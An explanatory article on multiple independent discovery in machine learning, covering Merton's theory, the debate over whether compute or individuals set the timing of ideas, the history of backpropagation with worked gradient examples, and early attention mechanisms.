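# Multiple independent discovery in machine learning, and what it shows about when ideas arrive

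## What multiple discovery is and what it is said to prove

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups find the same thing without building on each other's work. Machine learning, in which programs acquire their abilities from data, has several well-known cases. On 20 December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, in Amsterdam, posted a paper on what is now called the variational autoencoder, a way to train a program to generate new examples resembling its data. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind in London, posted essentially the same method 27 days later. Some AI forecasters read such cases as evidence that computing power and research effort largely determine when ideas appear (the input view). Others think the timing of important ideas depends largely on particular people and on luck (the individual view).

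In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton used the word "multiple" for a discovery that scientists make independently of one another, whether in the same month or many years apart. A doublet has two discoverers and a triplet has three. A singleton is a discovery known to have been made only once. Concurrent work means papers on the same idea that appear close together in time and whose authors say they did not build on each other. Rediscovery means finding an idea again without knowing of an earlier discovery that the field had forgotten or overlooked.

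### From a list of inventions to a hypothesis

The idea that discoveries come when their time is ripe has itself been discovered independently many times. Merton traced it to Francis Bacon, some 350 years before him, and noted that Comte, Engels and Einstein, among many others, had hit on it since.

The theory lacked a body of cases until 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions with two or more independent claimants in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" They compiled it mostly from histories of the sciences. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and sunspots, which four observers recorded in 1611.

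Ogburn granted that inventors are abler than most people. But the distribution of inborn ability in a population may stay the same for a very long time, and if it does, ability cannot explain why an invention comes in one decade rather than another. Knowledge and tools do change. He thought that once people had the boat and the steam engine, somebody would very probably combine them.

The list is rougher than its later fame suggests. Its compilers admitted that one claimant's contribution was often more complete than another's, and that the claims to the telescope and the steamboat were still in dispute. One entry pairs Archimedes with Simon Stevin, who lived some eighteen centuries later, so the two were probably not responding to the same newly arrived prerequisites. Another lists five discoverers of the conservation of energy. The historian Thomas Kuhn doubted that this was a simultaneous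 discovery at all, in a passage quoted in Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2018). He saw a "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon put the theory together.

As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a list of such cases shows that several people can have the same idea at about the same time, but how often this happens has to be measured.

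One could also draw up a long list of singletons, discoveries recorded only once. Ogburn argued that a single recorded discovery doesn't show that only one person could have made it, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has reason to invent it again. Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons are the cases that need special explanation.

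Merton pointed to how scientists behave. They hurry to publish and fight over priority, which makes little sense unless they expect somebody else to make the same discovery. Brooke counts this among the more plausible arguments for Merton's view. Many would-be second discoverers also stop before they leave a trace. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who recalled dropping a set of questions when he saw other authors pursuing the same line. And some ideas that seem to have had one discoverer turn out to have had several when historians read the notebooks. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many results unpublished, and others later found them independently.

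All of this makes it likely that the record undercounts multiples, but it does not show that all discoveries are multiples. If every singleton counts as a multiple that somebody interrupted, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis. Merton himself, quoted by Whitty, called it "apparently incorrigible". Merton was also more careful about inevitability than many who cite him. He wrote that we know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others were working on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers, and of what ability, are needed to make a solution likely within a given number of years. If a funding agency cut the number of researchers to one or two, a discovery that had looked inevitable might not come for a long time.

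### The argument applied to machine learning

Most of the machine-learning cases concern neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers *x*, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function *f*. Its output is *f*(*Wx*), where *W* is the table of that layer's weights, and this becomes the next layer's input.

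Training is the search for good weights. The loss *L* is a single number that measures how far the network's answers are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂*L*/∂*w*, one for each weight *w*. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope, from *w* to *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η sets the size of the step, and often repeats this many thousands of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

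A new idea about neural networks may need compute, data, software, earlier results and researchers' time before anyone can find it or show that it works. These are its enabling inputs. The input view holds that their arrival largely determines when the idea appears. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) states this view bluntly, arguing that people discover the "tech tree" and do not design it. It points to the modern process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found in 1886, and to the jet engine, which Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran within weeks of each other in 1937. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have an interest in this conclusion, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by advertising for engineers to join it.

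Applied to machine learning, the argument runs like this:

1. More than one group found many of the field's key ideas.
2. The groups worked independently, so none of them owed the idea to another.
3. What they shared was a set of enabling inputs.
4. Therefore the inputs, and not anything peculiar to one of the groups, set the date at which the idea appeared.

The number of multiple discoveries depends on how broadly one describes an idea. Kelly acknowledges this in his essay, where he calls the electric light bulb inevitable but Edison's version, with its carbonized bamboo filament, far from it. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries, isolated by secrecy, each derived the formula for the conditions under which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. Their equations differed in notation and emphasis, and only two of the teams used the formula in their experimental work.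 One can count this as six discoveries of the same thing or as discoveries of six somewhat different things. The same choice arises whenever two machine-learning papers share a principle but differ in the details that made one of them work.

The more serious gap is between the shared inputs and the conclusion. If everything an idea needs has been available for twenty years, and two groups find it in the same month because a competition has just drawn attention to the problem, then the competition set the date, not the shared inputs. A defender of the input view can reply that attention is also an input, since it amounts to researchers' time. That is fair, and Merton also listed the attention of enough investigators among the conditions. But nobody can chart researchers' interests years ahead, as they can computing power, so the more the argument relies on attention, the less useful it is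 for prediction.

Barnett and colleagues offer an example from AI itself. They infer from the chip-maker NVIDIA's revenue that the compute needed to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But the basic design of such models was already public by 2020, so the example shows how quickly a company scaled up a known design once enough compute was available. It doesn't show whether new designs arrive as quickly, which is the question multiple discoveries are supposed to help answer.

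### The case for individuals and luck

People who hold the individual view can accept that ideas have prerequisites, but they deny that the prerequisites determine the date closely enough to matter. An idea may be discoverable for decades while the few people able to see it work on something else. On this view, a doublet shows that two people were close to the idea at that moment, but it is little evidence about the years before, when perhaps nobody was. A list of multiples also excludes, by definition, every idea that nobody else would have found for another generation.

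Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a direct reply to Barnett and his colleagues, collects historical cases of this sort. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for astronomical calculations in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Drago argues that the scarce factor in AI is skilled people, and cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher. He adds that a few decisions moved the whole field forward: Google published the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models; donors who expected no return funded OpenAI at its start; and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed.

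Some of these examples are stronger than others. People had the idea of the wheel but did not use it. The billion-dollar offer shows what a company will pay to be ahead, but a six-month lead may be worth that much even if everyone would have had the same ideas within the year. The release of ChatGPT is a bigger problem for the input view, because it brought in money to buy compute. If a few decisions can change how fast the inputs grow, individuals affect when an idea arrives, even where the inputs determine the date.

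Merton thought this opposition was exaggerated. In his account, others would eventually have made a scientific genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of them to do so. Kelly reports a count in which Lord Kelvin took part in 30 multiples. On this account, the dispute is about the counterfactual delay, which is how much later an idea would have appeared if its actual discoverer had not found it. That delay depends on how many other capable people were working on the problem. If the input view implies delays of months and the individual view implies decades, a delay of two or three years would not clearly support either.

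### Three dates

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three dates in an idea's history. The feasible date is when all its enabling inputs were first present. The discovery date is when someone first worked the idea out, as far as records show. The adoption date is when it came into wide use. The input view, strictly taken, is the claim that the interval between the feasible date and the discovery date is short, so evidence about the adoption date does not test it.

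An idea can be adopted long after it is discovered. Gregor Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, but they had little effect until three botanists reached similar results in 1900. Merton compared such a case to a signal that is lost in noise and has to be sent again. He therefore rejected the view that all but one of the discoverers in a multiple are superfluous, because an idea is more likely to be heard when several people find it.

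In machine learning, a more specific cause of the delay is often that some ideas help only in large models. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory when a language model relates the words of a text to one another, dates from 2019. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* recounts that researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem and the benefit hardly showed. It became important once models had grown. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, already sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in use. For an idea like multi-query attention, compute determines when it is worth using rather than when it is found, and someone who looks only at the adoption date will mistake one for the other.

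Documents record when an idea was discovered and adopted, but we have to infer when it first became feasible. That inference easily becomes circular. If we decide that the conditions were ripe because somebody succeeded, then every discovery is prompt by definition. Ogburn recognized this difficulty in the case of the airplane. It had to wait for a light and powerful engine, but he could not list its other requirements fully enough to explain why it did not come ten years earlier. He remarked that people use the word "chance" for the factors they do not know.

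If the second group in a multiple was independent and would have finished when it did anyway, then without the first group the discovery would have been delayed by no more than the gap between the two. For the variational autoencoder, that gap was a matter of weeks. A singleton sets no such limit, which is why it matters so much whether the groups were independent.

### Degrees of independence

Independence is a matter of degree, and the clearest cases are those with no contact whatever. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in a book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. The historians on whom Whitty relies looked for a channel between the two mathematical cultures and concluded that the discoveries were independent. (Both men were dead by then, so the one-year gap lies between the printings,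 and the actual discoveries were earlier.)

Far more often the discoverers have a common background. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers, both building on a breakthrough that three other mathematicians had made in 2005. Whitty calls such a result an "unlocking idea". Shared reading of this kind fits the input view, which counts earlier results as inputs. But while the 2005 breakthrough explains why neither advance came earlier, it doesn't explain why both came some eight years later and within a year of each other.

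A group is less independent if it knows that something works, even if it has not been told how. OpenAI released o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, without publishing the training method, and the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes. DeepSeek still had to work out a method, but it already knew that the effort could succeed, which can be the main consideration in deciding whether to run an expensive experiment. The gap between the two groups therefore understates how long the discovery would have been delayed without the first group, because the second might have started later or not at all.

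A group's claim to independence is weakest when it has seen the other's draft or heard about it in conversation. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson proved the same theorem in algebra at nearly the same time, while in close contact at the same institution. In machine learning, groups usually learn of each other's work through preprints, which are papers that researchers post publicly before any journal or conference has reviewed them. Preprints make dates easy to check but independence harder to establish. Four weeks is little time to read a paper, repeat the work and write it up, but it is enough to improve a paper already under way. When the gap is six months, the case for independence depends much more on the researchers' own account of what they had read.

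### Why forecasters care

Someone who wants to predict AI progress can chart spending on chips, the supply of data and the number of researchers, and extend each curve some years ahead, but nobody can chart insight. If those inputs determine when ideas arrive, the charts are enough to predict progress, because the ideas will come roughly on schedule.

Forecasters already rely on a similar idea. A common measure, effective compute, is training compute multiplied by the factor that better methods and data save. If a developer's methods need only a quarter of the compute once required for the same result, its effective compute is four times its training compute. Epoch AI puts the saving at around tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of it to better data. Forecasters who project such a figure forward assume that improvements will keep coming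 at roughly the old rate. That is reasonable if the improvements are many and small, because luck in the timing of each one averages out. But Epoch AI also reports an analysis of gains from changes in algorithms in which two changes account for most of the total, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. With so few large steps, the timing of each one matters and averaging doesn't help much.

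The scarce input can also change. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that around 2011 the field seemed short of ideas, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as big (quoted in Willison 2024). After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, he would have known exactly what to do with it. A forecast based on compute would presumably have worked better after GPT-3 than around 2011.

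The counterfactual delay also affects how much anyone can change the pace of progress. Acting alone, a laboratory that keeps an idea secret or declines to pursue it changes little if rivals are typically weeks behind, but a great deal if they are years behind.

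## Backpropagation: found in several fields between the 1960s and the 1980s

Backpropagation is a way to compute the gradient of a neural network's loss, the list of slopes that training follows downhill. Nearly everyone who trains neural networks today uses it. Outside machine learning, it is called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, in which a computer finds exact slopes by applying the rules of calculus to each step of a program. According to *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), automatic differentiation is perhaps among the most rediscovered ideas in science. Control engineers, numerical analysts, a compiler writer and several people interested in the brain each arrived at the reverse mode between about 1960 and 1987. Many of them left accounts of what they were trying to do, so the case is unusually useful for testing the input view.

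### How the method works

In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) explains the method using a calculation with two inputs and three steps. He does not specify the operations; the table uses multiplication and addition.

| Quantity | Formula | Forward pass: value | Backward pass: slope of *u*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*₀ | input | 2 | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| *u*₁ | input | 3 | 2 × 15 + 1 × 6 = 36 |
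| *u*₂ | *u*₀ × *u*₁ | 6 | 9 + 1 × 6 = 15 |
| *u*₃ | *u*₁ + *u*₂ | 9 | 6 |
| *u*₄ | *u*₂ × *u*₃ | 54 | 1 |

The forward pass runs down the table and ends with the result, 54. The backward pass then runs up the table and calculates, for each quantity, the rate at which *u*₄ would change if that quantity rose slightly. The rate for *u*₄ itself is 1. Since *u*₄ is *u*₂ × *u*₃, and *u*₂ is 6, a small rise in *u*₃ raises *u*₄ by six times as much.

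The quantity *u*₂ affects the result by two routes. It enters *u*₄ directly, with a slope of 9 (the value of *u*₃). It also enters *u*₃ with a slope of 1, and *u*₃ already has a slope of 6. Its total slope is 9 + 1 × 6 = 15. The same method gives 36 for *u*₁, which enters both *u*₂ and *u*₃, and 45 for *u*₀, which enters only *u*₂.

The general rule is the chain rule of calculus, applied in a particular order. If *ū*ⱼ is the slope of the final result with respect to *u*ⱼ, then

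*ū*ⱼ = Σ *ū*ᵢ · ∂*u*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ,

where the sum runs over every later quantity *u*ᵢ that uses *u*ⱼ directly. Because the rule needs the slopes of the later quantities, the computation has to start at the end.

One could get the same numbers by tracing every route from an input to the result and multiplying the slopes along it. The two routes from *u*₀ and three from *u*₁ take seven multiplications in total. The backward pass takes four, and it works out the slope of *u*₂ once and uses it for both inputs. The difference is small here, but the number of routes can grow exponentially with the depth of the calculation.

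In training, the weights take the place of *u*₀ and *u*₁, and the loss takes the place of *u*₄. If 54 were a loss, a training program with a step size η of 0.001 would move *u*₀ from 2 to 1.955 and *u*₁ from 3 to 2.964, and the loss would fall to about 50.8. If one unit of a layer turns its summed input *s* into the output *f*(*s*), the slope of the loss with respect to *s* is the unit's error signal, δ. For a hidden unit, meaning one that lies between the inputs and the outputs, the rule becomes

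δ = *f*′(*s*) × Σ *w*ₖδₖ,

where the δₖ are the error signals of the units it feeds, the *w*ₖ are the weights on those connections, and *f*′(*s*) is the slope of the unit's own function.

### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to find a slope is to nudge one input and run the calculation again. Raising *u*₀ from 2 to 2.01 gives 54.4509, so the slope is about 45.09, close to the exact 45. But every input needs its own run, so the gradient of a function with *n* inputs takes *n* + 1 runs. A network with a million weights would need a million and one runs for a single training step. The forward mode of automatic differentiation, which Wengert described in 1964, gives exact slopes but has the same weakness, because it has to carry slopes forward through the calculation separately for each input.

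The backward pass gets all the slopes at once. Each elementary operation in the forward pass has one matching operation in the backward pass, and the match costs at most a fixed multiple of the original. So the gradient costs at most a constant times as much as the function itself, however many inputs there are:

cost(∇*f*) ≤ ω · cost(*f*).

Griewank gives ω = 3 for a function built from additions and multiplications, if one counts only the multiplications, because multiplying two numbers takes one multiplication and passing slopes back to both of them takes two more. The optimization researcher Philip Wolfe wrote in 1982 that the usual ratio was 1.5, and that many people wrongly believed it to be about *n* + 1.

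The saving depends on having a single final number, such as a loss, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of outputs. The backward pass also uses the intermediate values, here 6 and 9, in reverse order, so the computer must either store them or recompute them. This was a concern on early machines, which had little memory.

### Flight paths, circuits and rounding errors

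The earliest versions come from optimal control, the theory of how best to steer a system such as an aircraft. A flight path is a series of states, each determined by the previous state and the control setting at that moment. To improve the path, an engineer needs the derivative of the final result with respect to each setting, and can calculate these derivatives by working backward from the end. Henry Kelley, an engineer at the aircraft maker Grumman, published a gradient method for flight paths in 1960. Arthur Bryson presented one for multi-stage processes in 1961, and in 1962 Stuart Dreyfus derived it more simply, using only the chain rule. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces the essence of this backward calculation a little further back, to the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition that the best path must satisfy in continuous time.

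Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, pointed out that training a neural network becomes a standard optimal control problem, of the type that Kelley's and Bryson's formulas address, if all the training cases are joined into a single large network. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who went back to the original papers, sees a difference in efficiency between the methods of the 1960s and backpropagation. In *Who invented backpropagation?*, Schmidhuber (2014) writes that the earlier methods passed slopes from each stage to the one before it as full tables of numbers. They did not deal explicitly with connections that skip a stage, or save work where most connections are missing. He adds that such refinements may have seemed obvious to the inventors of those methods.

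Ostrovskii used the reverse mode for models of chemical processes, and Hachtel and his colleagues used it to optimize electronic circuits. Griewank places both in the 1960s, although the papers he cites for them date from 1971.

Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, had the idea in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He wanted to know how much the small rounding errors at each step of a computation would affect the final result. In the table above, the slope for *u*₂ is 15, so a rounding error of 0.001 in *u*₂ would shift the result by about 0.015. Adding up such terms over all the steps gives an estimate of the total error. According to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Linnainmaa's master's thesis apparently contains the first explicit description of the efficient method for arbitrary networks of operations. The thesis does not mention neural networks, and Linnainmaa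 did not promote his method as an efficient way to compute gradients. It drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, came to backpropagation around 1971 while looking for a mathematical model of intelligence. By his own account, he was translating into mathematics Freud's notion that emotional energy flows backward along associations. In his 1974 thesis, he applied the method to forecasting nationalism and made only preliminary remarks about neural networks. He described a proper application to neural networks at a conference in 1981 and published the paper in 1982.

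Bert Speelpenning arrived at the method through work on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. Bill Gear had asked him to generate efficient code for the derivatives that certain differential equations require. His 1980 thesis contains the first truly automatic implementation, which took an ordinary program and produced its backward pass. In 1983 Baur and Strassen published a version for rational functions, and many computer scientists know the method by their names. Griewank rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, after a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory challenged him to name a function whose gradient took much more computation than the function itself. By then backpropagation was already famous among neural-network researchers.

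Control theorists wrote about adjoints, Werbos about dynamic feedback, and numerical analysts about the reverse mode, so even a careful search could easily have missed the other versions. Decades later, Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) still found, in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, that machine-learning practitioners had taken little from automatic differentiation, although its reverse mode is older and more general than backpropagation.

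These fields did share the digital computer. Leibniz wrote down the chain rule in 1676, but hardly anyone needed the derivatives of a calculation with thousands of steps until machines could carry one out. Once they could, people with unrelated purposes found the method within a decade or so. This is the best evidence for the input view in the history of backpropagation.

### The cluster of 1982 to 1986

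Among neural-network researchers, the discoveries came much closer together. David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked out the method in 1982. David Parker found it the same year and published it in an MIT report in 1985. Yann LeCun published a similar technique in France, also in 1985. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version in 1986, and theirs was the one that spread. *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Widrow and Lehr, 1990) attributes its spread largely to the clear framework in which the three presented it.

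These researchers worked in the same field and on the same problem, which was how to train networks with more than one layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of networks with only one such layer. These networks cannot compute exclusive-or, for example, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. More layers remove this limit, but Minsky and Papert's intuition was that adding them would be unproductive, and nobody had a dependable way to train them. Rumelhart became interested in neural networks at a conference in 1979 and gave himself five years to find out what they were good for. He read *Perceptrons* and concluded that somebody had to work out how to train more than one layer.

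Rumelhart regarded the discoveries as independent. He counted at least three, and accepted that Shun'ichi Amari in Japan had probably made another in the late 1960s but not pursued it. Werbos accused nobody of plagiarism, but he believed the idea had spread from him by word of mouth. He remembered a party near Harvard where a stranger had heard of a "continuous feedback" that gave all the derivatives of a system in a single pass. He also noted that the official who turned down his proposal to apply the method to neural networks later helped to fund Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart firmly denied any influence and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after publication.

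Rumelhart's route to the method makes his account credible. He started from a training rule for single layers that Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. He extended it to several layers by treating every unit as linear, then put smooth nonlinear units back in, and saw only afterwards that the result was gradient descent. Someone who had been told about a quick way to compute derivatives would probably have taken a more direct path. A rumour might still have encouraged the group, but there is no evidence that they heard one.

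If Rumelhart's group had never existed, Parker's report and LeCun's paper would still have appeared in 1985, so the discovery would not have been delayed. Adoption might have taken longer, since neither publication had nearly as much influence as the group's work.

### Who gets the credit

Schmidhuber's complaint is more about credit than independence. When Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber published a long critique of the announcement, which he said contained six false or misleading attributions. He also objected that Hinton's most visible publications had left out essential earlier work. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* recounts his view that someone who popularizes a method deserves credit for that but not for inventing it, and that anyone who reinvents something must say so after learning of the original.

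Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He wrote that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the group had failed to cite them because it did not know the history. Hinton claimed credit for demonstrating that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations. The two men hardly disagree on the order of events. The missing citations may be a fault of scholarship, but they are also what one would expect from a genuine rediscovery.

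The date of the discovery depends on what counts as backpropagation. Passing derivatives backward through the stages of a process dates to about 1960, and the explicit method for any network of operations dates to 1970. Schmidhuber dates the first application of the efficient method to neural networks to 1981.

### Why the researchers of the 1960s missed it

Several people wanted such a method around 1960. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, described the difficulty in a 1962 book. The experimenter knows what the output units should do, but not what the units in the layer before them should do. Rosenblatt proposed sending error signals back from the outputs and used the term "back-propagating error correction procedure". But he set the signals by rules of thumb, and he acknowledged that no quantitative theory of such networks existed.

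At Stanford, Widrow and Hoff were already training single layers by gradient descent. They then worked on training networks with two adjustable layers, but found only rules of thumb that worked in small experiments. Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried" and that he couldn't imagine any way to do it. In the mid-1960s he gave up on neural networks and turned to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines.

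The obstacle was that Rosenblatt's and Widrow's units had only two possible outputs. Rosenblatt's gave 1 if their summed input exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. The slope of such a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. This makes *f*′(*s*) zero in the formula for δ, so no error signal passes back through the unit. A smooth S-shaped function such as *f*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ) removes the problem. If the summed input rises from 0.40 to 0.41, a step unit with its threshold at zero still gives 1, while the smooth unit's output rises from 0.599 to 0.601, which is enough of a change for gradient descent to work.

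Widrow and Lehr concluded that the idea never occurred to neural-network researchers in the 1960s, largely because they worked almost exclusively with units whose output was a step. Amari, who in 1967 described gradient training for a network with more than one layer, seems to be an exception. Researchers used step units because a neuron in the standard model, which dates from 1943, either fires or does not, and because a step is easier to compute than a smooth curve.

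The pieces of backpropagation were all in print by about 1962, but the people with the most use for them did not put them together. Widrow and Hoff had gradient descent, control engineers were passing derivatives backward by 1960, and Rosenblatt's own book has a section on units with continuous outputs.

### The people who turned it down

When Werbos put them together, he had trouble getting anyone to accept the result. By his account, his committee at Harvard doubted that the method would work and told him to win over somebody reputable. He argued to Minsky that smooth units offered a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and brought recordings in which real neurons fired in volleys of continuously varying strength. Minsky answered that everybody knew a neuron produced 1s and 0s, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. In 1972 Werbos cut the idea down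 to a plain 20-page paper. This time the committee agreed that it would work, but found it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He got his degree only after the political scientist Karl Deutsch gave him a forecasting problem to use it on.

Werbos said that Yu-Chi Ho was one of the people who doubted him. Ho and Bryson had published a textbook on optimal control in 1969 that contained a mathematically similar procedure. So even someone who knew the control version did not recognize it when a student brought it to him in another form. Most of this story rests on the memory of Werbos, who has a claim to priority. But Minsky raised the subject himself when an interviewer asked about research funding. He recalled that somebody had brought him the idea, and he confirmed that it was Werbos.

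Hinton's account of his own resistance is easier to trust because it reflects badly on him. When Rumelhart explained the method to him in 1982, Hinton replied that it couldn't work because units that started out alike would stay alike. Random starting weights prevent this. He then objected that training would get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although better settings exist. Later he tried to produce one obscure effect with the method, failed, and lost interest.

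He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of his own whose units switch on and off at random. He spent more than a year trying to make it work well, but it was very slow, and it got stuck too. When he came back to backpropagation in desperation, none of his group's students would program it, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend. He almost dropped the method again because the hidden units had not developed the code he expected, but then he noticed that the network's error was zero.

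Rumelhart wavered as well. For a meeting in 1983 he prepared slides on both backpropagation and another method, and at the last minute chose to present the other. A shortage of computing power cannot explain these years of hesitation, because the group was spending its computer time on the slower method. Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton's collaborator on the Boltzmann machine, tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine.

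### Whether the computers were too slow

Minsky later defended his judgment on practical grounds. He said that backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. He also expected it to get stuck in local minima. If he was right about the computers, Werbos had the idea before there was enough compute to use it.

By a rough estimate, large computers of the 1960s could have run some of the experiments that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986. Their network for exclusive-or needed 2,232 training steps, and their network for parity, which learned whether the number of 1s among four inputs is odd, needed 45,200. The parity network had four inputs, four hidden units and one output, with about 25 adjustable numbers. At some six arithmetic operations per number per step, training it took about seven million operations.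 A large 1960s machine doing 100,000 operations a second would have finished in little more than a minute. Papert, Minsky's co-author, said that anybody could have done these experiments without much funding even in the 1960s. He meant this as a criticism, because he thought such small problems proved little.

Larger demonstrations would have been harder in the 1960s. In 1986 Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text and caused much excitement. Training its 18,629 weights took about 12 hours on a minicomputer. By the same calculation, this required between five and six billion operations, which would have taken more than 15 hours on the hypothetical 1960s machine. That was possible in principle, but a student with an unpopular idea would probably not have got that much time on a large computer.

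Minsky therefore has a point about the use of backpropagation. Slow computers made it difficult to show that the method was worthwhile, and only experiments could settle the worry about local minima. Compute mattered far more to the later spread of deep networks on graphics processors. But the method can be worked out without a computer, and Linnainmaa had the idea in a park, so slow computers do not explain why Rosenblatt and Widrow failed to find it.

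### Which delays the inputs explain

Backpropagation became feasible for neural networks in about 1960, or 1962 at the latest. It was discovered in 1967 if one counts Amari, or in about 1971 if one starts with Werbos. The researchers who made the method famous did not have it until 1982.

The delay during the 1970s fits the input view reasonably well if researchers' time counts as an input. Few people worked on neural networks after *Perceptrons*. When interest revived in the early 1980s, several groups found the method within about three years. But the number of researchers depended on whether people thought the approach had a future, and a single book had done much to shape that opinion. A forecaster in 1965 could have projected the price of computing, but not the reception of a book Minsky and Papert had not yet published.

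The delay during the 1960s is much harder to reconcile with the input view. Two capable groups were working on this problel with the necessary mathematics and enough compute for small trials, but a shared assumption about neurons kept them from solving it. More researchers with the same assumption might not have helped, whereas one control engineer with an interest in neurons might have solved the problem quickly. The delay does not fit the usual individual view either, since the step took no rare genius and many people eventually managed it. It does leave a large role for luck in who happened to read or talk to whom.

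Backpropagation had been within reach for about twenty years when three groups arrived at it within a few years of each other in the 1980s. Someone who knew only about those groups might wrongly conclude that the idea had come as soon as it could.

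## Attention: related mechanisms in 2013 and 2014, and a single Transformer

Once people had a use for attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, it arrived much faster than backpropagation had. Four papers presented related versions of it between August 2013 and October 2014. The Transformer, which made attention the main component of a network instead of an accessory, came from one group at Google in 2017. Attention seems to support the input view well, but the Transformer is a harder test of it.

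### A weighted average with computed weights

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by weights that stay the same once training ends. Attention computes fresh weights for each input and uses them to take an average. Suppose a program is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to write "chat". It holds two lists of numbers for each English word: a key *k*, which it uses for matching, and a value *v*, which is the information to pass on. From the translation so far it computes a third list, the query *q*. The score of word *j* is the dot product *e*ⱼ = *q* · *k*ⱼ, which means that the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

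αⱼ = exp(*e*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*e*ᵢ),  output = Σⱼ αⱼ*v*ⱼ.

Here is the calculation with made-up numbers, a query of (1, 2) and a single number for each value:

| Word | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | 5 |
| black | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | 2 |
| cat | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | 10 |

The output is 0.114 × 5 + 0.042 × 2 + 0.844 × 10, or about 9.1, which is close to 10, the value for "cat". For the next French word, "noir", the program computes a different query. If that query is (1, −1), the scores become 1, 3 and 0, "black" gets the weight of 0.844, and the output falls to about 2.7. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can adjust the parts of the network that produce the queries, keys and values.

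### Four papers in fourteen months

All four papers used recurrent networks or compared their models with them. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted such a network to write a given text in realistic handwriting. The pen's path has about 25 times as many points as the text has letters, and nobody knows in advance which points belong to which letter. Graves first tried an earlier model of his own, the RNN transducer, with discouraging results. He then gave the network a "soft window" onto the text. At step *t*, the letter in position *u* gets the weight

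φ(*t*, *u*) = Σₖ αₖ exp(−βₖ(κₖ − *u*)²),

a sum of bell curves whose heights α, widths β and centres κ the network chooses at each step. The network then receives the sum of the letters, each multiplied by its weight. The weights depend on where a letter stands and not on what it is, they need not add up to 1, and the centres can only move forward.

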